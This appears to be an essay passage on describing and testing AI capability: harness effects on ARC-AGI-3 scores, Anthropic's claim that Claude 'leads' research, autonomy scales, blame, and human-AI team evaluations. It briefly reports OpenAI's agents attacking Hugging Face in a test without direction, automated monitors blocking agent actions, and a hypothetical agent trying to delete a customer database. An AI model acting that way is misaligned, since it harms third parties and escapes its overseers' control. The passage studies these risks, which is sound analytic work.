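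They distinguish this from attempts to make autonomous AI safer or to share its profits more fairly. They value such work but think it cannot cure the underlying problem, just as a more diverse aristocracy could not have cured the injustices of France before the Revolution. That judgment depends on their claim that autonomy must centralize power. If autonomy is only likely to do so, ownership rules, taxes and outside oversight might do more good than they allow. Their three commitments would still be attractive, because people often know things that designers don't and people affected by a decision have a claim to be heard.

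That claim is closer to humanism than to pluralism about intelligence. Siddarth and colleagues want technology to support human decisions within a framework of human rights. Yet the agents on the message board in July also divided their work, helped choose their methods and built on each other's discoveries. James Evans co-wrote both the 2021 paper and the 2026 article, and he treats intelligence as collective in both. The earlier paper focuses on human goals, while the later one describes a society in which most of the minds are machines. Both fit the pluralist claim about intelligence, so anyone who prefers the human-centred view needs a separate reason why humans should make the final decisions.

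## Describing what an AI system can do

Humanists and pluralists both object when someone credits a machine with a result and leaves out the people involved. A defender of the autonomy framing can answer that the machine did produce the result. The sentence "the model did X" is too short to show who is right, but a writer can extend it by answering four questions:

1. Who set the goal?
2. What did the *harness* supply? A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions during a task.
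3. What help did people give during the task?
4. Who checked the result?

Saying who set the goal keeps readers from mistaking operational autonomy for goal autonomy. Describing the harness shows what belongs to the system. The list omits the source of the model's general abilities because every language model learnt largely from human writing, so naming that source can't distinguish one achievement from another.

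### One model with two scores

OpenAI began releasing a model called GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The Chinese version of the launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model's score on a test called ARC-AGI-3 as 99.9 per cent, in a sentence that does not name a harness. The test consists of small puzzle games designed by the ARC Prize Foundation. Players get no instructions, so they have to find out by experiment what each action does and how to win.

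In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports scores from two harnesses. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved Astra's private reasoning from one request to the next, and condensed the record of a game when it grew too long. These are the scores at four of the six settings for how much the model reasons:

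| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

The two figures people usually quote, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, come from different effort settings as well as different harnesses. At maximum effort, switching from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter adds about 36 points. Raising the effort from low to maximum adds 45 points with the Standard harness but less than one with the Provider Adapter. So Astra gained little from reasoning longer once it had access to its earlier reasoning.

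OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

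The game designers set Astra's goals. ARC Prize lists "goal-setting" among the abilities it tests, but it uses the term for working out which result a game rewards. Astra showed no goal autonomy by doing this, because it didn't choose the result. Nobody helped Astra during play, and ARC Prize, not OpenAI, reported the scores.

A defender of the autonomy framing, a humanist and a pluralist could all accept this description: "Playing without human help, Astra scored 99.9 per cent on games whose goals it had to discover when the harness preserved its reasoning between moves, and at most 62.7 per cent when it had only its notes." Once the description specifies both harnesses, the argument over which score is really the model's is mostly about words. We don't call a person's memory a harness, though it also carries over from one move to the next.

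But they could still disagree about whether a harness brings out an ability or adds one. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* describes training on a very large body of data as what creates a model's abilities, and prompting and later training as ways to "elicit" them. This is close to the autonomy framing, and some evidence supports it in Astra's case. The Provider Adapter preserved what Astra had worked out for itself and didn't tell it how to win. Memory alone was not enough either, since Sol scored only 38.3 per cent with similar settings, though on a different set of games. A harness that contained a maze-solving program written by an engineer, however, would be adding an ability.

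ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another to handle fights and a third to predict where patrols would go. People supplied the environment that ran the programs, but Astra wrote them. ARC Prize attributes these results to the model and its tools together, because its human test-takers had no such help.

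Humanists have more reason to question the comparison with people. On its English launch page, OpenAI quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, who wrote that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, and its baseline for each level is the median number of actions among only those who completed it. With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than this baseline on 96 per cent of levels. OpenAI estimated in July that the average human tester would score 48 per cent on the public games, so a score near 100 is far better than typical human performance.

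Astra's result is a real achievement at learning unfamiliar games, but it isn't human parity in general. Bender objects that companies' claims about what their models can do extrapolate from finite sets of test questions. ARC Prize is careful to say that it isn't claiming Astra is AGI, and that its games, unlike much of the world, have fixed rules and definite goals.

Newspapers and websites compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW admitted in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had printed the same comparison, and reported that on the Standard harness Astra scored 62.7 per cent and Sol 7.8 per cent. Naming the harness would have prevented the mistake, and Astra's improvement would still have looked very large.

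### What Claude leads at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The word comes from a scale in Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (June 2026), which lists more than sixty tasks that make up AI research and rates each from 0 to 5 for how far AI automates it. At level 4, "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output.

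In ordinary English, the leader would be whoever requests, corrects and approves the work. Journalists understandably moved further from the definition. Ghaffary wrote in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Claude "drives" the work, and Yeni Şafak wrote in *Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic AI research* that Claude was "directing" it. A reader could easily conclude that Claude chooses what Anthropic studies.

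Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* includes figures that readers tend to miss when they see the word "leads". More than 90 per cent of the work is at level 3 or above, and in roughly two thirds of it Claude collaborates under close human direction. Claude has not reached level 5, full autonomy, in any area that Anthropic measured.

Anthropic based the index on internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to make the ratings. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky and that no standard method exists. Epoch AI calls its own ratings on the scale "quite subjective".

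A fair description would be "Anthropic's models estimated from company records that, in 26 per cent of the AI research and development they assessed, Claude did most of the work at people's request and under their supervision." Defenders of the autonomy framing can accept this without weakening their case, because the rise since February is still striking. Humanists and pluralists can accept it because it includes the people who make requests and approve results.

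The substantive disagreement is whether Anthropic should try to move the remaining work to level 5. A defender of the autonomy framing would see that as progress. But a task could move up a level because supervisors stopped correcting Claude, even if Claude hadn't improved. Supervision also takes time, and TNW's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck as Claude writes more code. A humanist might keep the reviewers anyway, because somebody should understand and answer for what the company builds. A pluralist might keep them because human reviewers notice mistakes that copies of the same model would share.

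People check individual results, but machines do most of the monitoring for dangerous behaviour. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. An automatic monitor examined their actions beforehand and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 20,000 that month. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of the most serious cases. The phrase "under human supervision" is therefore accurate about the tasks but misleading about the monitoring.

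Outsiders have had difficulty checking Anthropic's evidence. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the claims about automated research in an Anthropic risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected that a staff survey had too small a sample and that people tend to answer such questions inaccurately. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes a later investigation in which METR had much greater access. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could speed up other developers.

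According to the blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also concluded that AI's own work probably caused most of the speed-up. This is better evidence of Claude's importance to Anthropic's progress than the company's index is, because it concerns results and not only who did the work. But readers can't examine much of the evidence behind it. In *When AI Builds AI*, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that evidence on this subject depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

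### An enzyme and half a million lines of code

Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times then reported, in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, that a group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude.

The Copenhagen group claims that particular people contributed findings to this particular result. If the group is right, "Claude helped to discover it" gives too little information about who else did. Pluralists may point out that every discovery is collective, but this is equally true of the group's own work, which relied on earlier biochemists, and it doesn't address the group's more specific claim. Everyone could accept the description "Claude helped to identify an enzyme system that a Copenhagen group says it had already studied for four years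 and discussed with Claude."

The remaining dispute is largely factual. Dated laboratory notes and the group's conversations with Claude could show what Claude added to what the scientists already knew. If Claude added the decisive idea, a pluralist should say so, and if it mainly restated the scientists' ideas, a defender of the autonomy framing should stop counting this as a discovery by Claude. The answer also matters to humanists such as Tasioulas, who counts achievement among the things that make a life good. On his view, it matters who made a discovery even if science ends up with the same enzyme.

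With software, people may contribute most before the task begins. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, reported in 2026 that AI had translated Bun's 535,496 lines of code into another programming language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. To read all of those lines in that time, the engineer would have had to read about 81 lines a minute for ten hours a day, so the supervision can't have consisted mainly of careful reading.

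Engineers can also check a translated program by running the old and new versions on the same inputs and looking for differences, or by using tests that people wrote for the original. The old program shows in detail what the new one must do, so translating it is much easier than inventing it. Still, 11 days is impressive, because doing the same work by hand would take far longer.

An acceptable description is "AI translated an existing program of 535,496 lines in 11 days, under one engineer's supervision, according to the program's creator." With that description, the choice between "AI rewrote Bun" and "Sumner rewrote Bun with AI" is a matter of emphasis. It matters more whether the new version is as reliable as the old one and whether anyone understands it well enough to repair it. Defenders of the autonomy framing might not mind if nobody understands it, provided that AI can repair it,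 but humanists and pluralists usually would, because people would then depend on a program they couldn't examine or change for themselves.

### Scales of autonomy

Several researchers have tried to replace the vague word "autonomous" with levels, as Epoch AI does with its scale. The "levels of AGI" proposal by Morris and colleagues includes a scale for the role AI plays in working with a person. Mitchell and colleagues, who argued in 2025 against developing fully autonomous agents, ranked systems by how much a model controls the program around it.

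| Level | Epoch AI: AI's part in a task | Morris and colleagues: AI's role | Mitchell and colleagues: what the model controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | No AI | Nothing in the program's sequence of steps |
| 1 | Marginal | Tool | Which basic path the program takes |
| 2 | Assists | Consultant | Which functions run, and how |
| 3 | Collaborates | Collaborator | Whether to continue with another step |
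| 4 | Leads | Expert | New code, which it writes and runs |
| 5 | Autonomous | Agent | (no such level) |

The same system can rank high on one scale and low on another. Nobody helps AlphaGo Zero during a game of Go, so it would reach the top of Epoch AI's scale if that scale covered games. It would be near the bottom of Mitchell and colleagues' scale, because its designers fixed the steps of its search and it can't write code. A programming assistant that writes and runs new code, but needs a person to approve every command, would rank high on Mitchell and colleagues' scale and much lower on Epoch AI's. Both results are reasonable, because Epoch AI's scale measures how much people still do, while Mitchell and colleagues' measures how unpredictable a system might be if people stopped watching it.

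A level of autonomy also describes a system in use, not a model alone, because a user can double an agent's operational autonomy by deciding not to interrupt it. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code, its programming agent, works before handing control back to the user. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of these times rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The rise was smooth even when new models came out, and Anthropic suggests that experienced users were coming to trust the agent more. In a report on Claude's economic uses, Anthropic (2026) describes the autonomy it measures as "afforded to" Claude.

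The result also depends on which steps the test includes. Anthropic once had teams of employees program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball, then repeated the exercise with its model Claude Opus 4.7 working autonomously. In the repeat, Anthropic left out operating the manufacturer's physical controller, which Claude couldn't hold, and did not time a researcher retrieving the ball with the controller Claude had programmed. It ran three trials of the remaining steps. "Autonomous" is a fair word for those steps, and readers can judge that for themselves because Anthropic listed what it had left out.

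### Who gets the blame

Timaite and Castelle argue in *Agents without Agency* that any scale of this kind wrongly assumes agency is something an individual has more or less of. In their view, people attribute agency to one another, and they do so differently in different situations. In one study, some people who talked with a chatbot treated it as an agent and others didn't. Some languages mark the attribution in their grammar, so that "the boy" takes a different form in "the boy threw the rock" than in "the boy fell".

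Timaite and Castelle concede that Morris et al. and Mitchell et al. define their levels of autonomy by how much control a person keeps, which is a relation between the person and the machine. They object that both groups still treat full autonomy as something a system could attain by itself.

Timaite and Castelle's political argument starts from the idea that treating someone as an agent partly means expecting them to answer for what they do. If companies persuade the public that their models are agents, people may blame the models for harm instead of the companies that built and sold them. Timaite and Castelle therefore want regulators to decide when a system may count as an agent, in a form of "social licensing".

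Air Canada tried something like this defence. Its chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could claim a reduced fare after his flight, but the airline refused to pay. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected the suggestion and ordered Air Canada to compensate him. The case supports Timaite and Castelle's suspicion about motives, but it shows that the tactic can fail.

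Calling something an agent doesn't have to excuse anyone. An employer can be liable for what a delivery driver does at work, even though the driver is an agent. Companies can also shift blame without using the word "agent". In July OpenAI attributed Sol's poor results largely to the harness, but in the Chinese announcement in September it credited Astra with 99.9 per cent and didn't mention the harness in the same sentence. OpenAI can defend both statements, since it thinks tests should use the settings its products use. Still, a company that names the harness only when a model fails makes its models look more self-sufficient than they are.

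The claim that agency is something people attribute to a system is also compatible with measuring the system's operational autonomy. Observers may disagree about whether a program is an agent, but they can agree that it ran for nine hours and that nobody approved its actions.

### What denying autonomy can hide

Some people who worry about dangerous AI think criticizing the word "autonomous" could do harm. A government official who hears that no system is really autonomous may conclude that none can act without permission. OpenAI's agents depended on people in many ways when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but nobody directed the attack as it happened.

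Setting the standard for autonomy too high can also give false reassurance. Anthropic can truthfully say that Claude isn't fully autonomous in any measured area of research. But METR complained in its May review that the company's argument overlooked how much AI might speed up research before fully automating it. Even if AI hasn't reached the top level of the autonomy scale and people still approve every result, a laboratory could be changing faster than outsiders can follow.

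The best reply is to report operational autonomy without claiming self-sufficiency. An accurate sentence about the July attack would be "OpenAI's agents, in a test that OpenAI had designed, attacked another company without anyone directing them or giving permission." This names the company accountable for the test and makes the danger clear. "OpenAI attacked Hugging Face" would wrongly suggest that OpenAI's staff had ordered the attack, while "AI attacked Hugging Face" would leave out OpenAI.

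*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures that would make such reports about work inside AI companies more useful. The measures would track both the extent of automation and its effects on oversight, including incidents in which AI systems subvert human control. This improves on a single level from 0 to 5, because two companies could automate the same share of their research and differ greatly in how well they could stop it.

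Timaite and Castelle might still refuse to call any of this autonomy. They could call it "running without supervision" instead, and an engineer deciding whether to disconnect a system would learn just as much if the report included how long the system had run and what it could access.

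## Testing what an AI system can do

Most tests of AI compare a system with people. The usual target is *human parity*, which means doing a task as well as people do. Siddarth and colleagues think this target does people little good. They don't mind machines taking over work that machines do much better, but they object when laboratories aim at parity in tasks where machines have no clear advantage, because the resulting systems compete with people instead of helping them.

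### Human parity and the Turing Trap

Siddarth and colleagues borrow part of their argument from animation. Viewers like animated figures more as they become more lifelike, but find them disturbing when they are almost human. The paper suggests that automation has a similar "uncanny valley", where the least useful machine to build is one about as good as a person. Suppose a clerk earns $20 an hour and could earn only $15 elsewhere. If a machine does her work for $19 an hour, her employer saves $1 and she loses $5, so together they are $4 worse off. If the machine costs only $2 an hour, the employer saves $18 and she still loses $5, so together they are $13 better off. A machine much worse than the clerk wouldn't replace her at all.

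This reasoning works only if workers earn more than they could elsewhere, which Siddarth and colleagues think is common. It is also a weaker argument against research that matches human performance on the way to exceeding it, since machines seldom become far better than people at a task without first being about as good.

Parity is also hard to establish because people usually have to redefine a task before a machine can do it. In the nineteenth century, employers divided long calculations into steps so simple that the workers needed almost no mathematics. Calculating machines then replaced those workers, not the astronomers who had once done such sums themselves. In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) object to a similar shortcut, testing AI with exams designed for people. A law exam is a reasonable test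 of people partly because those who can answer its questions can usually also follow a client's story, but nobody can assume this about a machine that gets the same mark.

OpenAI's Charter sets economically valuable work as the target, but what counts as valuable changes. Siddarth and colleagues point out that economists used to ignore work in the home, and that programming would have meant nothing to most earlier generations. A laboratory that aims to match today's paid work treats the present economy as a fixed standard.

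In *The Turing Trap*, the economist Brynjolfsson (2022) is more concerned with the economic and political bargaining power that workers lose when machines can replace them. He calls this a trap because people who have lost that power can't easily change course. If AI instead *augments* people, helping them do more, they can still insist on a share of what they produce. Brynjolfsson also thinks augmenting people creates more value than replacing them. In his example, ancient Greeks with machines for making pots, weaving tunics and mending carts would have had plenty of leisure but no vaccines.

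Brynjolfsson accepts that AI that augments workers and AI that automates their work can both be very beneficial, but he objects that engineers, executives and policymakers have too much incentive to automate. The same program can do both, however. If it lets one translator do the work of five, it augments her, and four others may lose their jobs. Whether they do depends on how many more translations people will buy at a lower price, which no test of the program can measure.

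### Scoring people and AI together

Chess players call a team of a person and a computer a *centaur*. In *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) propose that researchers make more use of *centaur evaluations*, in which people and AI solve tasks together. They expect laboratories to build better assistants if benchmarks reward assistance.

Whoever designs such a test has to decide who takes part, what the person and the AI can each see and do, and how to score the result. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game* writes the team's performance as

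*Y* = *f*(*K*, *L*)

where *K* is the amount of text or computing the AI may use and *L* is the number of minutes the person spends. Setting *K* to zero gives the person's score alone, and setting *L* to zero gives the AI's. The formula also shows what a little more human time is worth. If ten extra minutes of a lawyer's attention raise the score for reviewing a contract from 80 to 88, each minute adds 0.8 points on average. The laboratory was still preparing its own evaluations when it published this description.

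*Team gain* is the score of humans and AI working together minus the score of whichever does better alone. Suppose a person gets 70 of 100 cases right, the AI gets 80 and the pair gets 77. The person gains 7 points from the AI's help, but the team gain is 77 − 80 = −3. This could happen if the person sees the AI's answer to every case and overrules it 13 times, correcting 5 mistakes and replacing 8 right answers with wrong ones.

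The gain of 7 is relevant when deciding whether to give the person access to the AI. The loss of 3 has to be considered when deciding whether the person should stay involved, although there may be reasons to accept it.

### Do people and AI do better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare different kinds of score, the paper used Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by how widely individual results vary. If results typically vary by 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points.

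People did better with AI than without it (*g* = 0.64), but on average the two together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23). The combination did better than people alone when people were better than the AI at the task (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

Three of the experiments they discuss had the same design and differed only in the task. Two of them show the pattern clearly:

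| Accuracy | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Person's gain | Team gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 14 points | −4 points |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 9 points | 9 points |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI. People can barely recognize fake reviews, for example, so they also can't tell which of the AI's judgments about reviews are wrong.

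Most of these experiments used AI that couldn't write or draw. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text and images. They found 420 papers with 1,955 comparisons. People again did better with AI than alone (*g* = 0.53), and the average team gain was again negative (−0.35). This team gain was lower than the 2024 estimate, but the margins of error overlap.

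Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, fewer than 9 per cent, came from experiments that had also tested the AI alone. The rest can show that AI helps people, but not whether there was a team gain or loss. AI agents also found and read the papers and extracted the numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues checked samples of 30 papers at each of three stages themselves and had a model from a different company or family check more, but they acknowledge that models from different families can make the same mistakes. The findings agree with the 2024 result, which came from an almost entirely different set of studies, so a serious error is less likely.

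These averages count against the pluralist expectation that a system will usually do better by consulting others. But in more than 95 per cent of the human-AI systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave its input and the person made the final decision, so the analysis isn't a good test of teamwork in general. In the 2026 analysis, teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. That finding is exploratory, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways too.

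Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *CentaurEval*, report a large positive team gain in programming. They gave 45 students and recent graduates four problems each, two with an AI assistant and two without. The best AI model solved under 1 per cent of the problems by itself. Participants fully solved 19 per cent alone and 31 per cent with help, a team gain of about 12 points.

But Luo and colleagues deliberately chose problems that AI rarely solved alone, accepting a type of problem only if a standard model failed at least 95 per cent of the time and several others at least 90 per cent. So the result shows that people can make good use of an AI that would fail alone, but not how often such problems come up at work. About half of the participants said they had switched to a fundamentally different approach that the AI suggested, so people weren't the only source of good ideas.

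A model that works well alone may still be a poor assistant. *CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) had models either do seven work tasks themselves or write advice for a weaker model that did them. On five of the seven, the model that did the task best was not the best adviser. On three, the weaker model did better without advice. People might have used the advice better than the weaker model did, and other models judged the results. Still, the findings are a reason not to choose an assistant by its solo score.

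### Programmers and novice biologists

In 2025 METR ran a randomized trial with sixteen experienced programmers, which Becker, Rush and colleagues describe in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The programmers listed 246 real tasks on large software projects they had contributed to for years, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI use on each task. They took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed, with an uncertainty range of 2 to 39 per cent. They had expected AI to save them 24 per cent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20 per cent.

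METR's trial is strong evidence that people can misjudge how much AI helps them. It is weaker evidence about programmers in general, because these developers knew their projects unusually well and used models from early 2025. The trial also didn't measure team gain, because it didn't test the AI doing the same work alone.

METR started a larger trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original group. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), it estimated that AI now reduced the returning developers' time by 18 per cent and the new recruits' time by 4 per cent. Both margins of error included no change. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because some developers refused to join a study that would make them do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had left tasks out of the study because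 they didn't want to do them without AI.

Once people depend on a tool, researchers struggle to find out how they would do without it, which is a general difficulty for joint tests of people and AI systems. The difficulty is itself a sign of continuing dependence, in this case of people on the AI system.

*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) proposes an experiment that would fill some of these gaps. Programmers would fix real software problems alone, with AI in real time, or by taking turns with AI, and the AI would also try the problems alone. Researchers would test the programmers' unaided skill on other problems before and after. A programmer and an AI that do well together today could do worse next year if the programmer is forgetting how to program, and an ordinary score wouldn't show this.

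Kulveit and colleagues also point out that tests for dangerous misuse already evaluate a person and an AI as a team, since a model can help with a biological weapon only if somebody uses it. They think testing the AI alone would greatly underestimate such risks. A trial by Hong and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, suggests that testing the AI alone can also overestimate them. Language models had done very well on written biology tests, so Hong and colleagues tested whether the models would help beginners in a real laboratory.

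In one study, researchers randomly divided 153 novices into two groups. Both could use the internet, but only one could also use language models. Over eight weeks, participants attempted tasks modelled on producing a virus from genetic material. Only 5.2 per cent of the group with language models (about four people) completed the central tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the group without them (about five people), so the difference means little.

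The group with language models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture, for example, 68.8 per cent succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without them. Hong and colleagues estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore rules out a very large benefit from those models on these tasks, but not a modest one. Because it used models from mid-2025, it is much weaker evidence of what a novice could do with a model released a year later.

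### METR's time horizon

METR also publishes the best-known measure of what AI can do alone. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task that it completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR calculates it as follows:

1. It pays people with relevant experience to do tasks in software, machine learning and computer security, and records how long they take when they succeed. Where it has no such record, it estimates the time.
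2. The model attempts the same tasks.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time.

If *t* is the human time for a task and *H* is the model's horizon, the chance of success is

1 / (1 + *e*^(−*β*(log₂ *H* − log₂ *t*)))

where *β* reflects how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose *H* is four hours and *β* is 0.6. The model should complete about 77 per cent of one-hour tasks, 50 per cent of four-hour tasks and 23 per cent of sixteen-hour tasks.

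A horizon of four hours refers to how long the tasks take METR's human workers, and the model might finish them in ten minutes. Those workers are skilled but new to the project, so the horizon doesn't mean that the model can replace an employee for half a day. On some tasks from METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers. A task that takes a newcomer four hours might therefore take a maintainer between 13 and 48 minutes.

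The figures for 2026 are unstable because the best models now complete nearly all of METR's tasks. The horizon is the length of task a model can complete half the time, so when a model rarely fails, one more failure can change the estimate a great deal. In February METR estimated a horizon of about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a margin of error of 6 to 98 hours. A correction to the method in March lowered the estimate to about 12 hours. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, and it warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer.

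This uncertainty doesn't make the whole trend doubtful. GPT-4, released in 2023, had a horizon of a few minutes, and no plausible error in METR's method could turn that into several hours. But the difference between horizons of 16 and 20 hours is too small to support any conclusions.

Anthropic reports a different kind of horizon, based on the length of the tasks people successfully complete with Claude. Kulveit and colleagues observe that this measures the user and Claude as a team, because users choose suitable tasks, correct mistakes and do some of the work themselves. A long horizon could therefore come from a capable model, skilful users or both.

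### Testing a system where people use it

Pluralists have in mind a larger group than one person working with one AI system. *Sociotechnical evaluation* tests a system where it is used, along with the people, equipment and rules around it. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three layers. For false medical advice, researchers could test how often a model produces it, how often readers believe it, and whether it harms public health or the public's trust in doctors. The harm also depends on how many people rely on the model and whether they believe it, so a model that seldom gives bad advice might still do harm if millions of people use it.

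The wider test revealed problems with Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease, which was more than 90 per cent accurate in the laboratory. Beede, Baylor and colleagues watched nurses use it at 11 clinics in Thailand for their 2020 paper, *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*. The system rejected 21 per cent of the first 1,838 photographs because their quality was too low. Many clinics had no room they could darken properly. Patients whose photographs were rejected had to see a specialist elsewhere, even if the nurse could see nothing wrong, and some would have had to miss a day's work. Slow internet connections also kept people waiting.

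No benchmark score could have predicted how far a patient would have to travel. Better lighting or different rules about rejected photographs could solve part of the problem without changing the AI. The results applied only to those clinics, that version of the system and the local internet service. A hospital with a darkened room and a fast connection might have had few of these problems.

The same reasoning applies to tests of people. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite disability advocates who object that standard intelligence tests ignore how a disabled person does in a wider social setting. Someone who works very well with an interpreter may do badly on an exam taken without one. The exam may accurately measure how she does alone, but an employer would learn more by watching her work with the interpreter.

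### Whether the task was worth doing

A pluralist could be satisfied with a test that included everyone who contributed and everyone affected. A humanist would also ask whether the task was worth doing. A person and an AI who wrote fake hotel reviews together, for example, might fool far more readers than either could alone. Their team gain would be large, but a larger gain would mean more harm.

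The humanist question also changes how to read a negative team gain. If only the score matters, a team gain of −3 is a reason to remove the person, so joint tests can support replacing people, which advocates of these tests wanted to avoid. Tasioulas would ask what else the person contributes. A teacher who marks essays with AI may grade slightly less accurately than the AI alone, but she learns what her pupils have misunderstood, and they know someone has read their work.

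Deciding who should judge what is worthwhile is difficult. *JobBench* (2026) uses workers' judgments: its 130 tasks, from 35 occupations, are ones that people in those jobs said they would like to delegate. The best of 36 models scored 45.9, and no model outside the Claude and GPT families scored above 20. The tasks reflect what workers want, but the models work alone, so the scores don't measure cooperation. A benchmark can therefore answer part of the humanist objection without addressing the pluralist one.

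Workers know better than most benchmark designers which parts of their jobs are tedious, but other people also have a stake in which parts are delegated. A doctor might gladly let an AI system phone anxious relatives, while the relatives want to speak to her. Workers' wishes may also reflect bad working conditions, as when a nurse wants to hand over conversations with patients only because she has 30 to look after. Tasioulas's objections to treating preferences as the measure of value apply here too.

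Blili-Hamelin and colleagues treat what is worth building, by whom and for what purposes as political questions, to be answered by democratic and participatory methods. This is a sensible way to choose tests that will guide public spending or hospital purchases, but a majority can still want something worthless or cruel. Humanists who believe that some goals are better than others still have to persuade people, and the result of a vote doesn't show whether they are right.

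### Why systems also need testing alone

A score for a team of people and AI can hide what the AI system does when nobody is watching. Suppose an agent tries to delete a customer database in one run out of 50, but an engineer stops it every time, so the team's record is perfect. If the company then lets the agent run 500 times overnight without the engineer, it should expect about ten unchecked attempts. A test that scored how well people worked with OpenAI's agents wouldn't have measured the risk of an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

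People who care about oversight have a reason to measure operational autonomy even if they would rather not increase it. A standalone test can check whether a system stays within its permissions, stops when told to and reports its own mistakes. Kulveit and colleagues accept that self-driving cars need such tests, and they don't want to abandon standalone evaluation. They recommend cheap standalone tests for every version, simulated users for comparing designs, and real participants when a system is close to release. Simulated users would save time, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that they probably understate people's biases, tiredness and variety.

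Team results also go out of date quickly. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that whether a problem requires cooperation depends on the model, and they used models from July 2025. If a later model can solve most of their problems alone, the pair's advantage may disappear. Something similar happened in chess. In a 2005 tournament open to any combination of people and computers, two amateurs with several ordinary computers beat teams that included grandmasters. Chess programs have since become so strong that a person's advice seldom improves their moves.

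Solo results become outdated too, but researchers can rerun an automatic test on the day a new model comes out. To repeat their study, Hong and colleagues would have to find another 153 novices and a laboratory for eight weeks. People also work with AI differently as they get used to it, so the same model might get a different team score a year later.

Calculating a team's gain also requires testing the AI alone. Without that test, joint evaluation can show that people do better with a system than without it, but not that the team does better than the system alone. Solo results still need the kind of details that explained Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, and an overall ranking still depends on how much weight each task gets.

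### Choosing a test

Suppose a clinic is considering an AI system that reads X-rays. It faces several decisions, and a good result on one test doesn't settle the others:

| What the clinic wants to know | What would help to answer it | What this leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Can the system safely read X-rays overnight without staff? | A test of the system alone, including what it does when something goes wrong | Whether it helps doctors during the day |
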